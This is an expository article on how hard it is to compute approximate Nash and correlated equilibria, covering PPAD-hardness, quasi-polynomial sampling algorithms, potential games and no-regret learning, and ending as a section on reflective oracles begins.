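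By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that a particular action's payoff shifts by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−kε²/2). With n actions per player there are 2n such payoffs, so the chance that at least one shifts that far is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). This bound is less than 1 when k exceeds 2 ln(4n)/ε², so at least one pair of samples keeps every payoff within ε/2 of its original value.

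That pair is an ε-approximate equilibrium. Every action in a player's sample comes from the player's equilibrium mix, so it was a best response to the opponent's original mix. Against the opponent's sample, it earns at most ε/2 less than before and any alternative earns at most ε/2 more, so switching gains at most ε.

An algorithm can therefore find an approximate equilibrium by testing every pair of samples of size k, without computing the exact equilibrium. Each player has at most nᵏ samples, so the running time is n to a power proportional to k, which is itself proportional to (log n)/ε². For fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

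The method is still impractical. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's theorem, which also keeps the players' payoffs close to their equilibrium values, uses k = 12 ln n/ε². With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.1, that is about 8,300 draws, which gives about 10^1,376 possible samples for each player and about 10^2,751 pairs. The simpler bound above requires only 1,659 draws but still leaves about 10^1,525 pairs. At this size it would be quicker to try every possible set of actions for each player and solve linear inequalities for the probabilities, since there are only about 10^602 pairs of sets.

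The meaning of ε also depends on the range of payoffs. If a bidder's possible results for a day span $1 million, ε = 0.1 allows it to miss out on $100,000, even if it earns only $20,000. A relative measure compares the loss with what the player could earn. Daskalakis (2013) proved in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* that relative approximation is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 100% in two-player games with payoffs between −1 and 1. Sampling can't help with this problem, because in some of these games every approximate equilibrium uses a fixed fraction of all the actions.

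### What fast algorithms guarantee

Polynomial-time algorithms for two players have improved slowly. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, give the history. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached ε = 0.3393 in 2008. Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 in 2023, and Dongchen Li and Hanyu Li reached about 0.3095 in October 2026. (Each figure is the limit of what the algorithm can achieve, to within any small constant.)

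A guarantee of 0.3095 is loose enough to allow some strange forecasts. In the game of two cars at a crossing, payoffs run from −5 to 1. If both cars always stop, either could gain 1 by going, which is a sixth of the range. Two cars that wait for each other forever are therefore in a 0.17-approximate equilibrium, which is within the guarantee.

The guarantees get worse with more players. The best guarantee for three players is 1/2, and a standard method turns a guarantee of α for any number of players into 1/(2 − α) for one more. This gives 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten. The values approach 1, which is no guarantee, since payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and any strategies therefore form a 1-approximate equilibrium.

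### Why two-player games resist better algorithms

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that no fast algorithm works for every constant ε if END-OF-A-LINE is hard enough. Under that assumption, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium for some constant ε takes at least n to the power (log n)^(1−o(1)) time, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the sampling algorithm is close to the best possible.

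Rubinstein's proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the conjecture that END-OF-A-LINE takes time 2ⁿ up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the size of the two circuits. Those factors are fixed powers of log n, so a running time of 2^(n/(log n)³) would still satisfy the conjecture. The usual assumption that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms is too weak for this proof. If this approximation problem were PPAD-hard, the sampling algorithm would solve everything in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time, and researchers expect END-OF-A-LINE to take much longer.

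The lower bound comes from encoding a small hard problem, of size n, in a large game. Rubinstein (2017), in a shorter article with the same title, describes a technique called birthday repetition that produces games with about N = 2^√n actions. If the original problem takes 2ⁿ steps, then solving the game also takes 2ⁿ steps, which equals N^(log N).

If the problem has 100 yes-or-no variables and each constraint links two of them, the variables can be split into ten blocks of ten. Each player chooses a block and a value for each variable in it, which makes 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 possible actions. Players earn higher payoffs for satisfying any constraints between their two blocks. Two random blocks have a good chance of being linked by a constraint, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. A game with about ten thousand actions can therefore encode a search through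 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

In an approximate equilibrium, the players may violate some of the constraints. Birthday repetition therefore needs a starting problem that stays hard even when a solution can violate a small fraction of its constraints. Nobody had such a problem for PPAD in 2016, so Rubinstein used a longer proof based on error-correcting codes.

The sampling algorithm's exponent also contains 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to prove that this dependence is essentially unavoidable when ε shrinks as the game grows but stays well above 1/√N. Earlier techniques could establish only a 1/ε dependence, because they give both players blocks of the same size, and for small ε two such blocks rarely have a constraint between them. Golowich gives one player a few large blocks and the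 other many small ones, then compresses the values in the large blocks with a code to keep the number of actions manageable. The theorem assumes PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which supplies the starting problem that Rubinstein lacked.

### With enough players, any slack below 1 is hard

Rubinstein's constant ε is small and unspecified, so nobody knows how hard it is to find an ε-approximate equilibrium in two-player games when ε is between that constant and 0.3095. Deng and colleagues close the corresponding gap for games with more players. Under PPAD-ETH, for every fixed ε below 1, there is some fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. This holds even if any fixed fraction of the players, short of all of them, may be arbitrarily far from their best responses.

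Their proof, which OpenAI models helped to find, turns a hard game G into a larger game. Each player in the larger game submits a list of t entries, and each entry names one action for every player of G. The game then filters the lists in t rounds. Round 5, for example, pools everyone's fifth entries, treats the pool as a set of mixed strategies for G, and scores each entry by how well its actions would do against the pool. It then cuts the weight of low-scoring lists until the total weight has fallen by a fixed percentage. A player earns 1 if its list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise.

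If each round removes 10% of the weight, less than 1% remains after 44 rounds, so the average payoff is below 0.01. If the pool were far from an equilibrium of G in every round, each round would have enough low-scoring entries to absorb the whole cut, and a list of each round's best entry would keep its full weight. With many players, one player's switch hardly changes the pool, so any player could switch to that list and earn nearly 1. This is impossible in an ε-approximate equilibrium if there are enough rounds and players for that ε. The pool must therefore be close to an equilibrium of G in some round, and an analyst can read it off.

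The required number of players doesn't depend on how many actions G has, but it may be very large. For ε = 0.9 it must be more than ten, because a fast algorithm can always find an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1 − 1/k in a k-player game.

### Populations in which some agents are far from optimal

The results above concern games written out as full payoff tables, which are too long for large populations. A common compact description is the polymatrix game, in which each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour in a network, must use the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs.

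Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant ε, even in polymatrix games where each agent has two actions and at most three neighbours. The problem is therefore hard as long as PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms, even if PPAD-ETH is false.

The exact limit is known for general graphical games in which each agent has two actions. An agent that mixes evenly earns the average of its two payoffs, so it can gain at most half the difference between them by switching. Everyone tossing a fair coin is therefore always a 0.5-approximate equilibrium. Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any fixed ε below 0.5. Unless PPAD equals P, no efficient method can guarantee a forecast with a lower ε than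 coin tossing for all of these games.

These theorems apply to equilibria in which every agent plays close to a best response. A forecaster might accept a few exceptions, since some agents in any real population have bugs or bad data. In 2016 Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that allowing a small fraction of exceptions doesn't make the problem easy.

They stated their conjecture for generalized circuits, which are networks of gates whose outputs can loop back as inputs. The gates do arithmetic, like the groups of players that add and multiply in the previous section. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives a precise version with gates that set a constant, scale, copy, add, subtract or compare. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that for some constants τ and γ above zero, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction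 γ of the gates to within an error of τ.

This is much harder to prove than the version without exceptions. The earlier constructions encode a long path in a chain of gates. One faulty gate can break the path and create a false end, so a solution with one fault in every thousand gates may contain no information about the real ends. The proof has to spread that information so widely that a few faults can't destroy it.

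The name refers to probabilistically checkable proofs, which a checker can test by reading a few random places. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) explicitly connects these proofs to circuits. If every false solution violates at least 1% of the gates, a checker who tests 300 random gates will find a violation about 95% of the time.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, which it released on 6 October. It is unclear whether the proof has been written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, cite the proof but still state one of their theorems as conditional on the conjecture. The theorem concerns a scheme for assigning goods such as dormitory rooms, in which students spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances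 of getting each room. By this theorem, finding prices that balance the market to within some constant error is PPAD-hard, even if every student rates every room as 0, 1 or one fixed value in between.

OpenAI's reduction is quasilinear, meaning that it lengthens an instance by only polylogarithmic factors. A reduction that squared the length would weaken a lower bound of 2ⁿ to 2^√L, where L is the new length. The quasilinear reduction keeps the bound nearly exponential in L, so Golowich's theorem on equilibria now needs to assume only PPAD-ETH.

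Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had already worked out what the conjecture would mean for populations. In polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per agent, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies for which all but a fraction δ of the agents are within ε of their best responses. Ignoring a small enough fraction of the agents therefore doesn't make the problem easy. But nobody has proved hardness for a specific value of δ. If the largest δ for which the theorem holds were one in a million, then in a population of 10,000 it would only show that it is hard to find strategies for which every agent is within ε of its best response.

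Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, proved that if more than 1/5 of the gates may fail, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every constant error. The conjecture therefore can't hold for fractions above 1/5 unless PPAD equals P.

Their algorithm compares two assignments. For the first, it ignores at most about a quarter of the gates with two varying inputs, so that the remaining feedback loops fall into clusters of bounded size, then solves the clusters in order by exhaustive search. The second sets every value to zero except the constants. This satisfies all the gates with two varying inputs, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 − 0 = 0, but may violate those with one. If a share x of the gates have two varying inputs, the first assignment violates at most about x/4 of all the gates and the second at most 1 − x. The worst case is x = 4/5, where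 both bounds are 1/5.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos also study a variant called Pure-Circuit, in which each value is 0, 1 or undetermined. If each value feeds exactly one gate, at most half the gates have two inputs, so the threshold falls to 1/8.

The same decomposition works for agents. Suppose each agent has a fixed number of actions and its payoff depends on at most two other agents. In polymatrix games, a fast algorithm finds strategies in which about three quarters of the agents play exact best responses. In graphical games, about three quarters play within any fixed error of their best responses. The forecast for the remaining quarter can be arbitrarily bad.

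### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

PPAD-ETH takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of the OpenAI algorithm that refuted ETH as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) times a polynomial. Since log log n/√log n tends to zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0.

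It does so extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the O, the exponent for a million variables is about 967,000. It falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

Deng and colleagues point out in a footnote that OpenAI's algorithm does not refute PPAD-ETH, because it reduces the exponent by less than a factor of log n and PPAD-ETH already allows a reduction by any fixed power of log n. This allowance matters because the algorithm applies to END-OF-A-LINE. A 3-SAT formula can express "this string is an end of a line" using a number of variables proportional to the number of gates in the circuits. If Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had conjectured a running time of 2^(cn) for circuits with n gates, the algorithm would have refuted that too.

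Other results lost their support when ETH was refuted. One is the second theorem in Golowich's paper, which had appeared less than seven weeks earlier. The theorem is about games in which two players answer a referee's independent questions without communicating. As Fortnow notes, the consequences of ETH may still be true even though ETH is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold, slightly weakened, under a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−c)) for any constant c above zero, where L is the length of the formula. Golowich's second theorem can probably be repaired this way, because it already allows for a small loss in the exponent.

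Rubinstein's conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm finds approximate equilibria of two-player games for every constant ε could hold even if PPAD-ETH failed by a much larger margin. Suppose the fastest algorithm for END-OF-A-LINE takes 2^(n^0.9) steps. PPAD-ETH would be false, but finding an approximate equilibrium in a game with N = 2^√n actions would still take N to the power (log N)^0.8 steps, which is more than any polynomial in N. A polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε would give an algorithm for END-OF-A-LINE that takes roughly 2^√n steps.

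The evidence for PPAD-ETH, like that for ETH, is mostly that no one has found a faster algorithm. The exact running times are therefore less certain than the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The results for large networks are safer still, since they require only that PPAD differs from P.

Some lower bounds do not depend on any conjecture. Rubinstein also considered algorithms that can learn about a game only by querying the payoffs from one combination of actions at a time. With n players, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in n to find an approximate equilibrium, even if a small constant fraction of the players may be far from optimal. An analyst who can only re-run a simulated market and record what each agent earns faces the same bound, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT or END-OF-A-LINE would not reduce the number of runs needed.

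## Games and weaker equilibria that can be computed

PPAD-hardness describes the hardest games in a class, so a narrower class may be easy to solve. The best-known easy class is two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an intruder attacks one of two servers, and a defender can guard only one. A successful attack is worth 3 on server A and 1 on server B, and an attack on a guarded server is worth nothing. The table gives the intruder's payoff, which is also the defender's loss.

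| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder attacks A | 0 | 3 |
| Intruder attacks B | 1 | 0 |

If the intruder attacks A with probability p, its expected payoff is 1 − p when the defender guards A and 3p when the defender guards B, so it can guarantee itself any v that satisfies v ≤ 1 − p and v ≤ 3p. Finding the largest such v is a linear program, a problem whose goal and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The solution is p = 1/4 and v = 3/4. The defender, who guards A with probability q, solves a similar program to find the smallest w that satisfies w ≥ 3(1 − q) and w ≥ q, which gives q = 3/4 and w = 3/4. Neither side can do better than 3/4 against the other's mix, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The intruder mostly attacks the less valuable server because the defender mostly guards the other one.

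The two programs have the same value in every game of this kind, which is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Each extra action for a player adds one unknown to that player's program and one constraint to the opponent's, so in a game with 1,000 actions per player, each program has only about 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 constraints. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Equilibrium selection isn't much of a problem either, since all the equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs.

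The method assumes that the opponent is trying to minimize your payoff. In games that aren't zero-sum, the opponent pursues its own payoff instead, so preparing for the worst is no longer the same as playing a best response. One measure of how far a game is from zero-sum is the rank of the table you get by adding the two players' payoffs. The rank is 0 if every entry is zero. Otherwise, it is 1 if each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* that polynomial-time algorithms can find exact equilibria in games of rank 0 and 1, but that finding them is PPAD-hard at rank 3.

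### Potential games

Five delivery vans each choose between two roads. When k vans use a road, the trip takes 10k minutes on road A or 20 + 5k minutes on road B. If all five start on A, each takes 50 minutes. One van switches to B and cuts its time to 25 minutes. A second switches and cuts its time from 40 to 30. A third would go from 30 to 35 by switching, so it stays on A. The two vans on B would go from 30 to 40 by switching back, so they stay too.

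This always happens in congestion games, where each player's delay depends only on how many others use the same resources. Robert Rosenthal proved it in 1973 with a potential function. Here, the potential is the sum, over all roads, of the delays with one van, two vans and so on up to the current number. With all five vans on A, it is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150. The first switch removes the 50 and adds 25, and the second removes the 40 and adds 30, which leaves 115. Each switch replaces the mover's old delay with its new one, so every improving move lowers the potential by the amount that the mover saves. The vans have finitely many combinations of routes and can never return to an earlier one, so the moves must stop at a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes.

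The vans stopped after two moves, but *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that in some congestion games players need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium. Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium in congestion games is complete for PLS, the class of search problems that can be solved by a finite series of local improvements. In the hard instances, according to *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011), almost every starting point is exponentially many moves from an equilibrium. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) shows that in potential games, finding a combination of actions in which no player is choosing its worst action is just as hard as finding a pure equilibrium.

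Mixed equilibria are also hard to find exactly. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved that finding any equilibrium, mixed or pure, is complete for CLS, even if the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. CLS is the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS.

The difficulty disappears if players ignore small gains. Suppose 50 vans have delays scaled to lie between 0 and 1, roads never get faster as vans join, and a van switches routes only if it saves more than 0.01. The potential can't exceed the sum of the vans' delays, which is at most 50, and each switch lowers it by more than 0.01. The vans must therefore stop within 5,000 switches, at which point they are in a 0.01-approximate equilibrium. So in potential games, unlike general ones, simple selfish adjustment gives us a decent reason to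 expect an approximate equilibrium, provided that players move one at a time.

### Structure that doesn't help

Zero-sum games are no longer easy to solve when each side has two members who choose independently. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is then PPAD-complete if the required ε shrinks polynomially as the game grows. With two intruders, the chance that both attack server A is the product of their probabilities, so the constraints are no longer weighted sums. If the members of each team could share a random number, the team would act as a single player. With 100 actions per member, it would have 10,000 joint actions, which linear programming can handle.

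In the intermediate case, where a team plays against a single adversary, finding an equilibrium to exponentially fine accuracy is CLS-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether games between small teams are also hard when ε is constant.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, reached similar results at the same time by studying an optimization problem. One party sets some variables between 0 and 1 to make a function small, and an opponent sets the others to make it large. The goal is to find a stationary point, where neither party can use a small change to move the function in its own favor at more than a tiny rate. A single party can follow the slope downhill and measure its progress by the function's value, but with two opposed parties no such measure is available in general.

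They proved that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even for functions like x₁x₂ + x₁y₁ − y₁y₂, which only multiply variables in pairs, with each variable in at most three terms. If every product paired an x with a y, the problem would be an ordinary zero-sum game. It is hard because of terms like x₁x₂ and y₁y₂, which multiply two variables belonging to the same player.

The proof encodes two PPAD-hard problems in one function. The function combines a Pure-Circuit instance with a copy of the second problem for each of the circuit's values. At a stationary point, if all the values pass correctly from gate to gate, they solve the circuit. If one is corrupted, the variables in its copy solve the second problem. Either solution is enough for the reduction.

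Finding an equilibrium can also be hard when the payoff tables are very simple. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games where every payoff is 0 or 1 and each row and column of a player's table contains at most three 1s. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard when ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. With at most two 1s per row and column, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an exact equilibrium.

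The shrinking ε matters here. If both players mix evenly over 1,000 actions in such a game, no action can earn more than 3/1,000, so the pair of strategies is automatically a 0.003-approximate equilibrium. But it is a poor forecast, because 0.003 may be all a player could hope to earn.

### Are only contrived games hard?

All these hard games were constructed by reductions to encode END-OF-A-LINE. Markets are not designed that way, so typical games may be easy. One way to test this is to fill the payoff tables with random numbers. In a random two-player game with n actions per player, a given cell is a best response for each player with probability 1/n, so it is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n². There are n² cells, so the game has one pure equilibrium on average, but about 37% of large random games have none.

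Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007), in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, proved that when payoffs are independent draws from a uniform or normal distribution, a game nearly always has an equilibrium in which each player mixes exactly two actions. The chance that it has none is at most of order 1/log n. An algorithm that tests single actions, then pairs, therefore usually succeeds in about n³ log log n steps. This doesn't guarantee a polynomial average running time, because the algorithm may fall back on an exponential method when the search fails, and 1/log n shrinks far too slowly to compensate. Collevecchio and colleagues found algorithms with polynomial average time for random games with payoffs of 0 and 1, for nearly every density of 1s. Whether such algorithms exist for random games in general is still open.

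Finding an approximate equilibrium of a random two-player game requires no search. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) cites a result that if each player has n actions and chooses among them with equal probability, their strategies form, with high probability, an approximate equilibrium with ε = √(log n/n), which is about 0.08 for n = 1,000.

Another test starts from a hard game and adds noise. If hardness depended on finely tuned payoffs, small random errors would destroy it, and several experts conjectured that they would. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proved otherwise. With payoffs between −1 and 1, finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-hard after adding independent noise to every payoff, even if the size of the noise is a fixed constant that doesn't shrink as the game grows.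 (The reduction uses random numbers, so the result assumes that randomized algorithms can't solve PPAD quickly either.)

The construction replaces each action of a hard game with a large block of copies. If players spread their probability over many copies, the noise averages out and leaves the original payoffs. But noise could by chance create a cell that is very good for both players, and they could settle there. To prevent this, the construction adds a random zero-sum game, in which any cell that is unusually good for one player is unusually bad for the other, so that in every equilibrium the players spread their probability over many copies.

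The proof uses blocks so large that a hard game with b actions becomes a game with b¹⁰⁰ actions. This growth is polynomial, but it turns ten actions into 10¹⁰⁰. A better proof might need far fewer copies. As it stands, the theorem gives little information about noisy games of the size people play.

I don't think either kind of result fits the games that bidding agents face. An advertiser's payoffs at multipliers of 1.50 and 1.51 are close because the same auction rule produces both, whereas in a random game they would be unrelated. Errors in the payoffs are also related. A retailer that overestimates the value of a click misjudges a whole table of payoffs in the same direction, whereas Boodaghians and colleagues perturb each entry separately.

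Boodaghians and colleagues mention that equilibria are easy to find in games where a small change in the payoffs barely moves the equilibria. To check whether the games in a particular market have this property, an analyst could change the inputs slightly and solve the games again.

### Correlated equilibria by linear programming

The alternative to narrowing the class of games is to weaken the equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently, so the chance of each cell is a product of unknown probabilities. A correlated equilibrium has one unknown probability μ for each cell, and no products. For every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative b, the condition is

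Σ μ(a, s) × [uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s)] ≤ 0,

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and the sum runs over the others' actions s. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. All of this is linear.

For the two cars at a crossing, let s be the probability that both stop, a that only car A goes, b that only car B goes, and c that both go and crash. When A's advice is to stop, going instead would gain 1 if B has stopped and lose 5 if B is going, so obedience requires s ≤ 5b. The other conditions follow in the same way:

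| Advice | Condition for obeying |
| --- | --- |
| A stops | s ≤ 5b |
| A goes | 5c ≤ a |
| B stops | s ≤ 5a |
| B goes | 5c ≤ b |

The traffic light, with a = b = 1/2, satisfies all four conditions. The mixed Nash equilibrium, with s = 25/36, a = b = 5/36 and c = 1/36, also satisfies them, each with equality.

An analyst who doesn't know which equilibrium the cars will play can still use the program to bound the probability of a crash. Since a and b are each at least 5c, the total probability, which is 1, is at least 11c, so the cars crash with probability at most 1/11. A device that chooses a crash with probability 1/11 and each of the two safe crossings with probability 5/11 reaches this limit.

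With two players and 1,000 actions each, the program has a million unknowns, which is manageable. With fifty players and two actions each, it has 2⁵⁰, too many to solve for directly. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found an algorithm that avoids this problem for games with short descriptions, as long as each player has a modest number of actions and expected payoffs are easy to compute. It works on the dual program, a companion problem with few unknowns and a huge number of constraints. The dual has no solution, but each step of the search for one produces a set of independent mixed strategies, and a suitable average of these is a correlated equilibrium.

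### Why no-regret play gets there

Coarse correlated equilibria need no central program. Suppose players have played T rounds, and no player's total regret exceeds R. Let a device draw one of those rounds at random and recommend the actions from it. If player i commits to a fixed action b instead, its expected gain is

(1/T) × Σₜ [uᵢ(b, sₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, sₜ)],

where aₜ is what the player did in round t and sₜ is what the others did. The sum is at most the player's regret, so the gain is at most R/T. The record of play is therefore an (R/T)-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If every player is a no-regret learner, R/T tends to zero.

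Simple learning rules achieve this. One of them, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected average regret of at most √(ln n/(2T)) after T rounds. For 100 actions, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 23,000 rounds. Each player needs to know only what its own actions would have earned.

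The objection that a market can't find an equilibrium that a laptop can't find therefore doesn't apply to this concept. At the crossing, the concept even gives a usable forecast. If neither car's average regret exceeds 0.05 per meeting, the cars crash in at most 10% of their meetings, whatever learning rules they use. But the theorem describes all the meetings taken together, and the strategies can keep changing while their average settles.

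Swap regret, a stricter kind of regret, measures how much a player would have gained by replacing each action with some other action every time it played it. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) recall in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that average play approaches the set of full correlated equilibria if every player's average swap regret tends to zero.

### Games with too many strategies

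These methods work only when each player has a short list of actions. In a sequential game, a strategy is a plan with a move for every situation that might come up. A player with 100 possible decision points and two moves at each has 2¹⁰⁰ plans, and the linear program needs a variable for every combination of the players' plans.

It then matters when the players see their advice. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Player 1 can stop and take 1.25, or continue to a second stage where the two players must coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and the other gives 1, and a device chooses between them by tossing a coin. Continuing is worth 1.5 on average, so player 1 should continue. But if player 1 sees the whole plan at the start and it contains the outcome worth 1, stopping is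 better.

If the device reveals each piece of advice only when it is needed, the result is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which polynomial-time algorithms can find. If players see their entire plans in advance, the result is a normal-form correlated equilibrium, and how hard it is to find was an open question for years. In November, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Their method finds a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is also an approximate correlated equilibrium. It then reduces this to at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations of plans, where N is the number of ways the game can end, and solves a linear program to find their exact probabilities.

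Cheval and colleagues also proved PPAD-hardness for two players, but only when the number of combinations in the answer is limited. Without that limit, a fast algorithm may still exist. Bounding outcomes, as in the crossing example, is much harder. Deciding whether some normal-form correlated equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given amount is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

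Correlated equilibria are easier to compute in Markov games of fixed length, in which players observe a common state and their actions determine both their payoffs and the next state. Anagnostides and colleagues work backwards from the last stage. At each state, they choose a correlated equilibrium in which a player who follows the advice gets about the same payoff whatever the advice is. A player who sees the advice early therefore has no reason to avoid that state. With S states, A actions, H stages and n players, the running time is S × (AH/ε)^O(n), so the method is practical only for few players.

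In some games, players choose a point in a space instead of an action from a list. For example, a firm that divides a budget among d campaigns chooses a point in a d-dimensional space. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on such games in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*. In its central example, player 1 chooses a point x and tries to match player 2's point, while player 2 tries to match f(x) for a given map f. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, each point recommended to player 1 must be an average of values of f at other recommended points.

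This is PPAD-hard for any polynomial limit on the number of recommendations, once the required accuracy is fine enough, even though it sounds much easier to satisfy. Learning doesn't avoid the problem, because any algorithm that guarantees polynomially small swap regret against every opponent needs exponentially many rounds in d. Ordinary no-regret learning can still find coarse correlated equilibria.

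Even a coarse correlated equilibrium becomes hard to compute in discounted Markov games, which have no fixed end and give less weight to later payoffs. An autobidder with a budget faces a similar situation, since its spending today limits its bids tomorrow. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that finding a stationary equilibrium, whose advice depends only on the current state, is PPAD-complete for two players with two actions each, even if only one player influences the next state.

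If the advice may also change over time, Daskalakis and colleagues' 2023 decentralized algorithm learns an equilibrium in polynomial time. However, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that players need shared randomness to carry out the equilibrium. Bidders that belong to competing retailers would need someone to supply that randomness.

Yorulmaz and colleagues study players who learn without shared randomness or communication. If PPAD-ETH holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring such players to a coarse correlated equilibrium at every polynomially small ε. Their algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time in 1/ε for a fixed discount factor, which leaves little room for improvement.

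A quasi-polynomial algorithm is still very slow here. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and ε is 0.1, the algorithm has to plan 51 steps ahead. Its error bound after T repetitions of a game with H steps is proportional to T^(−3/(3H + 1)). With 51 steps, halving the bound takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as many repetitions, whereas multiplicative weights in a one-shot game needs four times as many.

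## Reflective oracles: mutual prediction that no computer can carry out

So far the obstacle has been the time it takes to calculate an equilibrium from a description of the game. Agents might instead reach one by predicting each other and responding, but this can fail because no program can make all the predictions, even with unlimited time.

If Matcher and Mismatcher are programs that predict each other by running each other's code, they loop forever and neither ever shows a coin. (A theorem by Stephen Kleene makes it possible to write two programs that each contain the other's full code.)

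A time limit breaks the loop but lets only one of them predict the other correctly. Suppose Matcher stops simulating Mismatcher after one second and assumes that it will show heads. If Mismatcher has two seconds, it can run Matcher to the end, see that it shows heads, and show tails.

Cleverer methods of prediction can't work for both programs either. If both are deterministic and both finish, one of them loses. The loser would have won by showing the other side, so if it responded correctly to its prediction, the prediction was wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a computer with full details of its opponents can predict them, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game."

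More powerful machines have the same problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will eventually finish. A program with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, but an opponent that also has one is no longer an ordinary program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a similar mismatch between predictors and what they predict persists for every deterministic oracle.

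### An oracle that may answer at random

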